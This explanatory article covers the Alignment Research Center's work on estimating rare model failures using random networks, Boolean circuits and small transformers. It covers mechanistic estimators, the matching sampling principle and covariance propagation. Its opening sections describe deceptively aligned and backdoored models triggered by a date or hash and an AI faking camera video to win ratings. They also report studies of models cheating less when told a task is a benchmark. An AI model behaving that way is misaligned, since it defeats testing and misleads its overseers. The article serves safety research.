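# Random networks, Boolean circuits and small trained models as tests of worst-case alignment methods

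## Why test alignment methods on models nobody would deploy

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it studies the language models that companies sell. A smaller line of work studies far simpler systems, such as untrained neural networks, circuits built from logic gates, and language models much smaller than commercial ones. These systems have no practical use, but a researcher can compute the right answer to a question about one of them and then check whether a method that uses less computation finds the same answer. A family of simple functions used for this purpose is called a toy model class. Much of the work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation unconnected with the ARC Prize and its ARC-AGI puzzles.

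ARC's researchers study models this far from real systems because they want methods that would work even if training had produced a model that deceives its overseers. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how such a model would behave elsewhere.

### Failures too rare to show up in tests

Developers check a model mostly by running it. They also use red teams (people or programs) to look for inputs that make the model behave harmfully, then train the model until it no longer does so on those inputs. This process, called adversarial training, can only remove failures that the red team has found.

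Some failures appear only after heavy sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The paper also notes that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day.

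In that experiment, drawing more samples was enough to expose the failures. Jacob Hilton of ARC described a case where it would not be in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*. In his example, a model checks on every input whether the year 2032 has arrived. It behaves exactly as its developers want until then, and does something else entirely afterwards. Testers can change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but a capable model may detect that the articles are inconsistent. A cleaner version uses a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but very hard to invert. If the trigger is any input that hashes to a long string of zeros, testers might know the exact trigger condition and still be unable to produce an input that meets it.

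Researchers call a model of this kind deceptively aligned. Deceptive alignment is closely related to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only on a rare trigger input, typically because somebody planted them. Backdoors are easier to define mathematically, and Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) treats them as a formal analogy for deceptive alignment.

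Present models behave somewhat differently under test, but not always in the direction that would suggest deception. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas a deceptive model would aim to do better in them. Telling the agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, although telling it what the evaluation was for did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), found a more worrying shift. On one task that invites cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate fell only from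 57% to 53%. The post reports a couple of days' work on a single task, and the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may not conflict with OpenAI's. Neither study caught a model concealing a catastrophic plan, but both make it harder to predict a model's behaviour in use from a clean test record.

### Rejecting a method on paper

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, described its approach to research in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between thinking of an alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story in which that algorithm yields an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he drops or repairs the algorithm without waiting for evidence that the story would come true.

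In one of Christiano's examples, an AI is guided by human feedback. A model predicts the video that cameras would record if the AI carried out some plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that earn high ratings. Suppose the model comes to represent the world more accurately than the raters do. Some plans will involve tampering with the cameras in ways no rater can see, and faked video can look better than video of any real outcome, so the AI will choose a plan that fakes the video. Christiano does not know when or whether this would happen, but it is consistent with everything he knows about the world, and that is enough for him to keep looking for another algorithm.

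The worst-case method is attractive because it is fast. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. The method also justifies testing on toy cases, because an algorithm that is supposed to work whatever a network learns has to work on simple and extreme examples too. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that survives this kind of testing at 25–50%.

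One objection is that the networks in these stories do things no real network learns to do, such as simulating physics atom by atom. Christiano replies that he would not trust a technique on complicated cognition if it failed on simple cognition, since he knows of no proposal that relies on complexity to work. That seems a fair reply for existing proposals, but a weaker one for proposals nobody has thought of yet. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in its own summary that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

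The larger difficulty is that the full demand is too strong. It calls for an algorithm that reads the weights of any network and accurately estimates how often it fails. According to Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), this is at least NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm for it is known. Someone could build a model that misbehaves exactly when its input satisfies a certain logical formula. Anyone who could distinguish a tiny failure rate from zero could then determine whether the formula has a solution, which is a standard example of a hard problem.

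Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what it outputs on each input. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that inspecting a finished network would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled in this way. Formal proof doesn't avoid the problem, because a proof about a network must allow for the worst possible interaction between its parts, which makes the resulting bounds loose. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) adds that a lack of structure is very hard to prove even where everyone believes in it. For example, the digits of π appear to have no pattern, but nobody has been able to prove it.

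The logical formula also suggests asking average-case questions, about randomly drawn members of a class, which can be manageable when worst-case questions, about every member, are not. Suppose the formula consists of m clauses, each of which fails on one of the eight settings of its three variables. If somebody picked the formula at random, then a random input satisfies it with probability (7/8)^m, averaged over all possible formulas. This estimate is sensible and takes almost no computation. But it is badly wrong if somebody chose the formula because many inputs satisfy it. The Alignment Research Center expects that treating a trained model as a random one would likewise give a terrible estimate of its failure rate.

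### The quantity to estimate

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple three-part training scheme that shows where an estimate would be used.

- M is the model, which turns an input x into an output M(x).
- C is a catastrophe detector, which reads an output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not.
- D is a probability distribution over inputs.

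The average of C(M(x)) over inputs drawn from D, written E[C(M(x))], is the probability that the detector goes off. Developers adjust D to maximise this probability while adjusting M to minimise it. This resembles red-teaming, except that the red team only has to describe a range of inputs that contains a dangerous one, without having to find it. In the 2032 example, the team could randomise the president's name and every other detail it was unsure of, hoping that a few of the resulting articles would be convincing. Running C on every output after deployment would be simpler, but C may be far slower than M.

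One of the scheme's two gaps is that M may fool the detector, C. C might be a weaker but trusted AI system with extra time, permission to question M, and the ability to run its own experiments. Even a poor detector could be enough, because a model that deliberately seeks catastrophe will sometimes set it off and a benign model almost never will. A good estimate of the probability of setting it off would therefore distinguish the two. But the estimate is worthless if M can identify harmful outputs that C has no chance of recognising. ARC hopes to fix this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look normal for an unusual reason.

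The other gap is that E[C(M(x))] may be far too small to measure by sampling (Monte Carlo), which means running the model on N random inputs and averaging the results. The random errors of individual runs partly cancel in the average, so its variance is that of a single run divided by N. The typical error is the square root of this variance, so it falls as 1/√N, and each further decimal digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs.

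Sampling works poorly for rare events. If a catastrophe has probability p, estimating p from N samples gives an average squared error of about p/N. Guessing zero without running the model gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) also points out this threshold.

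Knowing how a model works can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of catastrophe. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and the structure of M and D shows that they are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find this out, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always held on the same inputs, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

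### What the toy models are made of

The plainest kind of neural network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It takes a list of n numbers, multiplies it by a grid of numbers called weights, and applies a fixed function to each entry of the result; then it does the same again, layer after layer. The usual fixed function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With two hidden layers the whole network is

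M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)),

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the grids of weights. The width of the network is n.

Random initialisation sets a network's weights to random values before training adjusts them. Wu and colleagues draw every weight independently from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking much as they pass through the layers. A network in this state computes nothing useful, but it is a typical member of a precisely defined random family, and mathematicians can prove theorems about typical members of such families.

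A Boolean circuit is simpler still. Its inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and its parts are gates that compute AND, OR or NOT. The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 only if all three bits are 1, so its average output on random inputs is 1/8. An estimator that treated the two brackets as independent would multiply 1/4 by 1/4 and get 1/16, which is too low because both brackets depend on x₂.

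### What the simplifications give up

ARC wants to replace sampling with a mechanistic estimator, an algorithm that deduces a model's average behaviour from its structure, without assuming that untried inputs resemble those already tried. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such an estimator, given suitable advice, can always do at least as well as sampling for the same compute. The advice, written π, is a short extra input that describes structure in the weights. In the circuit above, the advice could be that x₂ is shared. To make progress, researchers relax the worst-case problem in several ways, often more than one at once.

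- Random weights in place of worst-case weights give up any guarantee about a particular network that training, or an adversary, has singled out.
- Advice supplied for free gives up the question of how anyone would find it, since the conjecture in its basic form asks only that it exist.
- Advice built during training, by a second algorithm that watches the training run, gives up the hope of checking a finished model whose training nobody watched.
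- Simple architectures give up features of practical networks such as the attention layers of transformers, the design behind most language models, and the repeated use of the same weights in recurrent networks.
- Gaussian inputs, which are lists of independent bell-curve numbers, give up real data such as users' questions, whose distribution researchers know only from examples.

Random weights are probably the most serious of these concessions, because the failures that worry the Alignment Research Center (ARC) come from training. ARC hopes to extend its methods to trained models by having the second algorithm watch the training run and record structure as it forms, before anything could hide it. This is also its answer to scrambled weights. If watching took as much compute as the training itself, total compute would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

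The table lists the main classes of model on which researchers have tried estimators. Random MLPs have had the most attention lately, and in 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest on them with the competition platform AIcrowd. The transformers, from the Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), have about a million parameters and are the only entry in which training set all the weights.

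| Model class | A typical member | What the method estimates | Origin of the member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean circuits | AND, OR and NOT gates acting on bits | Share of inputs on which the output is 1 | Random, or worst-case with advice |
| Intersections of half-spaces | k directions in n-dimensional space | Chance that a random direction is at most 90° from all k | Random |
| Logical formulas (k-CNFs) | Clauses joined by AND, each an OR of k variables or their negations | Share of assignments that satisfy every clause | Random |
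| Sign matrices | A square grid of entries, each −1 or 1 | The permanent, a determinant without the minus signs | Random |
| Random MLPs | A wide ReLU network before training | Average output on Gaussian inputs | Random |
| Two-layer MLPs | A network with one very wide hidden layer | Average output on Gaussian inputs | First layer random, second trained |
| Small transformers | A language model with one to four layers | Chance that a chosen rare token (a word or piece of one) is the model's top prediction | Trained |

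## How an estimate is judged

Between 2022 and 2025 ARC changed what it counted as success. At first it looked for an estimator whose answers would be consistent with each other, roughly as a rational person's beliefs are. Since 2025 it has compared an estimator's error with the error of sampling with the same amount of compute.

### Coherence conditions

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a kind of reasoning common in mathematics, which can be illustrated with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we don't know how x being prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime, the natural guess is to multiply the two probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)² for both being prime. The paper calls this default the presumption of independence, and it can be revised. If x is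 an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, and correcting for this and similar facts raises the estimate by about 30%. The same default gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, which is far too high because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

The paper defined a heuristic estimator (now called a mechanistic estimator) as an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value. It resembles a proof checker, but it always returns a number, even when the arguments don't settle the value. Christiano and colleagues wanted it to meet six conditions.

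- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If somebody proves that X is at least 0, some form of the proof keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments also leaves it unchanged.
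- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

Some reasonable-looking programs fail these conditions. One candidate returns the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The program then returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). These estimates total 2, but the four products always sum to 1. The authors knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, and they could state two of them (on irrelevant arguments and on independence) only informally.

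They did not require a valid argument to always move the estimate closer to the truth, though many readers would expect that condition. An example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows why. The quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, all values from 0 to 9 are equally likely for each digit, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5. The true sum is 78, so a valid proof has made the estimate slightly worse.

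Nobody could have predicted the direction of that change without doing the calculation, and the 2024 paper turns this into a requirement. Its principle of unpredictable errors holds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it ought to have corrected any error it could predict. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y in the light of a set of arguments Π. The simplest formal version, iterated estimation, requires that

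G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is a subset of Π. In the example, the estimator's forecast of its own answer after the proof about √101 must be 90 if it has not yet processed that proof. A stronger version, error orthogonality, requires the error in the estimate of Y to be uncorrelated, by the estimator's own reckoning, with its estimate of any other quantity X from the same arguments or fewer. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

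A program could satisfy either version by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning the number the rule requires, without reasoning any better about anything else. Even the simplest equation contains the estimator's own code, so it does not determine what the estimator should return on an easy question.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried judging errors by their average over a known distribution of expressions. They called an estimate "accurate" with respect to a predictor X if its error multiplied by X averages to zero. This is easy to satisfy when there are few predictors. Let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0. The estimate 3c₂ has an error that averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate, but the same is true of the constant estimate 0. With more informative predictors, the condition becomes very hard to meet. For the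 expected product of many correlated Gaussian variables, finding the right weights for combining even simple partial estimates is computationally intractable. For the permanent of a matrix, the combined estimate could be negative even when every entry was positive. They gave up on accuracy as a criterion and did not find a satisfactory formal version of the principle.

In its summary of the paper, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that linearity and respect for proofs had held up over time, but that some estimators satisfy both and still behave unreasonably. A coherent estimator can also be far from the truth, and none of these conditions sets a standard for error at a given amount of computation. A researcher therefore could not use the conditions to decide which of two coherent estimators was better, or whether either was good enough to use on a neural network. ARC later acknowledged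 that it had had no particular benchmark for its progress.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC did try a numerical score in 2024. Surprise accounting measures how well an explanation accounts for some behaviour:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. The surprise of the explanation counts the details that happened to come out right. The other term measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given only the explanation.

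The Alignment Research Center illustrated this with a circuit of eight input bits that outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four. The best explanation, that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

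Surprise accounting and the matching sampling principle judge estimates by different criteria. Surprise accounting counts every bit of the explanation but ignores how long an estimator would take to use it. The matching sampling principle counts only error and running time, and allows advice roughly as long as the network's list of parameters without penalty. Surprise over typical inputs is also a poor guide to rare catastrophes, because they add almost nothing to the total surprise. In a discussion of its post, the Alignment Research Center said it was considering other objectives for events too rare to sample.

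Hilton explained the change differently in his 2025 talk. He said that when ARC worked with bits of surprise, it was hard to say why any particular formal requirement was necessary. If an explanation is whatever allows good estimates, the reason for the requirement is obvious, because an explanation that fails it is no use.

### The matching sampling principle

Let M_θ be the function computed by an architecture M with parameters θ. It takes n random bits and returns a number, and the goal is to estimate the average of that number over all 2ⁿ inputs. For the safety problem, M_θ includes both the model and the catastrophe detector. It can also include a generative model that turns random bits into realistic inputs, so using uniform bits is less restrictive than it seems.

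The Alignment Research Center began with a simple version of the conjecture. For every architecture M there exists an estimator G_M. For every θ there exists advice π of length O(|θ|), meaning at most a fixed multiple of the number of parameters. And for every tolerance ε > 0, G_M(θ, π, ε) satisfies three conditions:

- it runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²);
- its squared error is at most ε² Var(M_θ(x)), where the variance is over random inputs x;
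- it is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error are what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 equally often, its variance is 1/4, so the typical error is 0.005.

This version fails because the advice π can contain the answer. If the average output is 0.42, π can be 0.42, and an estimator that outputs π meets the limits on time and error without analyzing the network.

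ARC's repair was to give M a second input, a context c. The estimator now has to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over x for a randomly drawn c, using advice chosen before anyone draws c. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

A single number is no longer enough, because the right answer changes with c. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction by an outsider, points out that a table of answers isn't enough either. If c has 100 bits, the table needs about 10³⁰ entries, far beyond the permitted length. Advice that works for most contexts has to capture something about how the network produces its outputs.

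The condition concerns the average over c because some architectures run c as a program on x. Accuracy for every c would then require analysing every possible program with advice written before the program is known. In a 2026 comment on David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano described the aim as a single explanation that allows good answers to typical questions about a network. An unusual question that takes n bits to specify may require n more bits of advice.

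The principle is simpler for a toy class. For random networks, θ is empty and c is the complete list of weights, so there is nothing for the advice to describe and it drops out. A method succeeds if its squared error, averaged over randomly drawn networks, is no greater than the error from sampling with the same compute. ARC calls this the average-case version.

The tolerance ε can almost be dropped too. A larger function can run M_θ on m random inputs and average the results. It takes m times as long and has 1/m of the variance, so matching one run of it is equivalent to matching m runs of M_θ. However, the same estimator has to work for every m.

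So far the principle requires only that good advice exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds a training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into the parameters θ. The seed fixes the initial weights and the random choices of training data. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into the advice π and takes at most a fixed multiple of T's running time. The error is then averaged over s as well as c. The main version is the special case where T and E both have unlimited compute, so T can output the worst parameters and E the most helpful advice. The principle does not specify how E would find structure in practice.

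The estimator doesn't have to check that its advice is true in either version. ARC argues that checking would sometimes be impossible. Suppose T tries a huge number of random settings and keeps one whose average output is exceptionally high. An algorithm that follows the training run can record that this happened, but there may be no short proof of it. To make checkable advice workable, ARC would allow |θ| times as much running time, which is a trillion times as much for a model with a trillion parameters.

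Matching sampling is a weak standard for the rare events that motivate the research, because a guess of zero has a smaller error than sampling until the number of runs approaches one over the event's probability. If that probability is 10⁻¹⁸, an estimator could match sampling at any practical number of runs by returning zero. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every θ, however unstructured, would far outperform sampling on trained networks, which are highly structured. This is plausible but does not follow from the principle.

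### What "mechanistic" means

The conjecture would be trivially true if it didn't require the estimator to be mechanistic, because sampling always matches itself. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely contrasts deduction from a network's structure with induction from its observed outputs.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which the estimator and sampling return very different answers. Suppose a simple argument about M_θ suggests an average output of 0, and the advice contains nothing else. The estimator runs M_θ on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. It should then return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs give only 100 of the 2ⁿ terms in the average and there is no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the others. If n is 100, the estimator's answer is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, while sampling would return 1.

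If M_θ does always return 1, sampling is right and the mechanistic estimate is about as wrong as it could be. ARC accepts this because it believes that a short explanation of why the function always returns 1 would then exist, and that the estimator should return 1 only if the advice contains that explanation. Requiring an explanation makes more sense for a model that may behave well only under test than for an ordinary function, where it looks unreasonable. A hundred good outputs from such a model could have a cause that is absent after deployment.

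The rule applies to parts of the network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sample inputs, the Alignment Research Center does not allow a mechanistic estimator to assume that they are correlated in general. The rule also forbids sampling a new object built out of the network, however elaborate.

Random choices are allowed, however, as long as they only determine what to examine. ARC's example is to estimate the average of the Liouville function λ(i) over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. The function is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Sampling and mechanistic estimation can both compute λ for m randomly chosen numbers and add up the results. Sampling then divides the total by m, while a mechanistic estimator based on the presumption that the values are unrelated and average zero divides by 2³⁰.

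With 1,000 numbers, sampling is typically off by about 0.03. If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is only around 0.00003, so the mechanistic answer of practically zero is about a thousand times closer. There is good reason to expect this behaviour. Mathematicians have proved that +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run, and the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of primes, implies that as the range grows, the average shrinks almost as fast as it would for coin flips.

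### Structure and leftover randomness

ARC supports the conjecture by arguing that a surprising average must have a cause. Its main example is a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits. A naive calculation puts the average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. If the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a gap of 0.01 cannot be due to chance. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs would detect the gap.

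One possible cause is that gates share inputs, as in the earlier three-bit circuit. If the advice records which gates share inputs, the estimator can correct its calculation without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output, which leaves 1,024 distinct cases, and 49% of them happen to give 1. That is 502 cases instead of the expected 512, well within the normal variation of about 16, so the 49% needs no explanation. The advice records that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator runs all 1,024 cases to get the exact answer, using about a tenth of the computation that 10,000 samples would take.

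With a budget of 512 runs, the mechanistic estimator can check half of the 1,024 cases and count the rest as 50/50. If the outputs are random, its average squared error is about 0.00012, against 0.00049 for sampling. In this example, sampling comes closest to the mechanistic method at this budget. ARC expects that for many functions the best mechanistic estimate will be only slightly better than sampling over some range of budgets, so it conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling.

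The example is convincing partly because it clearly separates structure from chance. Nobody has shown that every computation divides this neatly, that its structure always fits into O(|θ|) bits, or that an estimator could always use that structure in the time allowed. ARC expects the advice to be short because it thinks an object with far more independent structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

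The conjecture also has bold consequences. Suppose c is a randomly chosen computer program, forced to stop after a million steps, and the estimator gets no advice. Every program has some chance of being drawn, so the average error can shrink to zero only if the estimator eventually gets every program right. It would have to find all the relevant structure itself, presumably by systematic search.

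### Whether the conjecture can fail

ARC holds that if an estimator does worse than sampling even with its advice, the advice must have left out some of the structure. One could object that this makes the conjecture unfalsifiable. ARC can attribute any failure to incomplete advice, and because it has never defined "mechanistic", it can reject an awkward success as not really mechanistic.

Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raised a related problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC then expected to leave some facts about a network unexplained, and he could not see how it would decide which ones. Christiano conceded in a 2026 reply that this was a difficulty. ARC had been prepared to accept, as a brute fact, that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, and it was unclear why it should not accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything about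 a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only about data from outside the system. By this standard, ARC should be able to predict how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning against a particular opponent, and its prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing out games. Christiano writes that if ARC fails, it will not be able to excuse the failure by saying that the fact is an empirical regularity.

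Hilton replied to the point about the missing definition by saying that very few borderline cases remain. ARC's researchers ask whether an algorithm ever relies on the assumption that some unidentified cause carries over from one input to another. Hilton admitted that they cannot yet state this test precisely enough for outsiders to apply it. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's research, suggests judging borderline methods by whether they help with the tasks ARC cares about.

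Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) goes further than the matching sampling principle by conjecturing that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster as compute grows than the best empirical method does. Christiano calls ARC's programme a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that, if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will be clear within 6–12 months.

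These replies work reasonably well for particular cases. Once people agree that an algorithm is mechanistic, anyone can compare its error with that of sampling on a class of random networks. The general conjecture is much harder to refute, because it asserts only that a suitable estimator and advice exist. To disprove it, someone would have to show that for some architecture no mechanistic estimator works, and nobody can prove that without a definition of "mechanistic". For now, the only possible evidence against it is repeated failure on classes where ARC expects to succeed.

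## Boolean circuits and the search for reasons behind coincidences

Circuits are the oldest of ARC's toy model classes. Christiano and colleagues proposed them in 2022 as a simple setting for studying heuristic arguments. Although a circuit is only a fixed list of gates, the researchers could not find an estimator that always behaved sensibly on circuits.

### Estimating how often a circuit outputs 1

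Given a circuit with n input bits and one output bit, the task is to estimate the fraction of the 2ⁿ possible inputs on which it outputs 1. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the gates can include XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Running the circuit on every input gives the exact answer, but 100 input bits allow about 10³⁰ inputs. A general shortcut probably doesn't exist, because an exact count, like the exact failure rate of a network, would show whether a logical formula has a solution.

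Sampling gives an approximate answer, but it can't distinguish a fraction of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², because any feasible sample from either circuit would be all zeros.

An argument from structure can easily separate them. Suppose the output is the AND of 256 intermediate values, each equal to 1 half the time, with no apparent connection between them. The natural estimate of the probability that the output is 1 is 2⁻²⁵⁶, and with 512 such values it is 2⁻⁵¹². If someone then proves that two of the 256 values are almost always equal, the first estimate should double to 2⁻²⁵⁵.

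### Working through the gates

The simplest estimator, mean propagation, assumes that the inputs to every gate are independent. It goes through the circuit in order and gives each value an estimated probability of being 1. If a gate's inputs have probabilities p and q, the rules are:

- an input bit gets 1/2;
- NOT gives 1 − p;
- AND gives pq;
- OR gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q);
- XOR gives p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

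Mean propagation takes about as long as running the circuit once, and it is exact if the circuit never uses a value twice. It can fail when one value feeds two branches that meet again. Christiano and colleagues give a three-bit circuit that ends in an XOR of two gates, each of which outputs 1 with probability 3/8. Mean propagation estimates that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 30/64, nearly a half. But the two gates share an input and usually output the same value, so the circuit outputs 1 on only 2 of its 8 inputs.

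The earlier circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), for which mean propagation gives 1/16 instead of the true 1/8, is small enough to correct by hand. Call the two brackets A and B. For bits, AND is the same as multiplication, and the average of a product is

E[AB] = E[A]E[B] + Cov(A, B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when two values tend to be high together. Mean propagation leaves it out. Covariance propagation estimates it for every pair of values, using this rule for products:

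Cov(XY, Z) = E[Y] Cov(X, Z) + E[X] Cov(Y, Z).

The covariance of x₂ with itself is its variance, 1/4, and different input bits have covariance 0. The rest follows in three steps.

1. Cov(A, x₂) = ½ × Cov(x₁, x₂) + ½ × Cov(x₂, x₂) = 0 + 1/8 = 1/8.
2. Cov(A, B) = ½ × Cov(A, x₂) + ½ × Cov(A, x₃) = 1/16 + 0 = 1/16.
3. E[AB] = 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is correct.

The product rule is exact here because x₃ has no connection with A. In general it is a guess, because it ignores any relation among X, Y and Z that does not appear between pairs of them. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an extension of the presumption of independence, in which we assume there is no three-way relation unless someone has pointed one out. The Alignment Research Center counts the method as mechanistic.

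### Where the estimators fail

With a few more gates, covariance propagation can produce an impossible estimate. Let A still mean x₁ AND x₂, and consider the circuit (A AND NOT A) AND NOT A, which never outputs 1. Covariance propagation correctly gives the part in brackets a probability of 0. But the product rule gives that part a covariance of −3/32 with NOT A, so the estimated probability for the whole circuit is −3/32. The error comes from leaving out a three-way relation, and including it brings the estimate back to 0.

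Christiano and colleagues generalised the method to do this. Their version, cumulant propagation, also tracks higher cumulants, which describe relations among three or more values. They wrote that tracking more of these kept improving the estimates in practice, but they did not report the experiments. ARC later applied cumulant propagation to wide neural networks.

The amount of computation grows quickly, because a circuit with n gates has about n² pairs of values and n³ triples. The advice π can therefore list the relations worth tracking, and the estimator sets the others to zero. Those zeros can contradict the relations it tracks. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z. If the advice omits the pair X and Z, the estimator sets their covariance to 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a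 square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42.

The estimator can avoid the problem for pairs of values by tracking every pair. For relations among more values, the authors knew of no fix that avoided an exponential slowdown. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would discard information, and the estimates would no longer add up consistently. Cumulant propagation met all six coherence conditions in the 2022 paper except respect for proofs.

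A dishonest adviser can distort an estimate without saying anything false. Suppose the quantity is a sum of many random-looking terms and each argument reveals one of them. An adviser who reveals only positive terms can push the estimate far too high. Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. If a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, they average zero, but the side arguing for a high total raises the estimate by 2 with each argument while the other side lowers it by only 1. Christiano and colleagues concluded that a robust estimator would need information about how its arguments were chosen. They thought the problem was probably confined to badly behaved quantities.

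### Gowers's principle

These methods are useful only if, whenever the default estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason that can be given as advice. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

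One real example dates from 1853, when Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those leaving remainder 1. The heuristic explanation is that the primes and their powers together should divide evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must lean towards 3.

Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities have explanations of this kind. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they had no formal standard for a good argument and were judging their own arguments.

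### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. This didn't work because many deep random circuits give the same output on every input anyway, and because a verifier could test a few random inputs and ignore the explanation.

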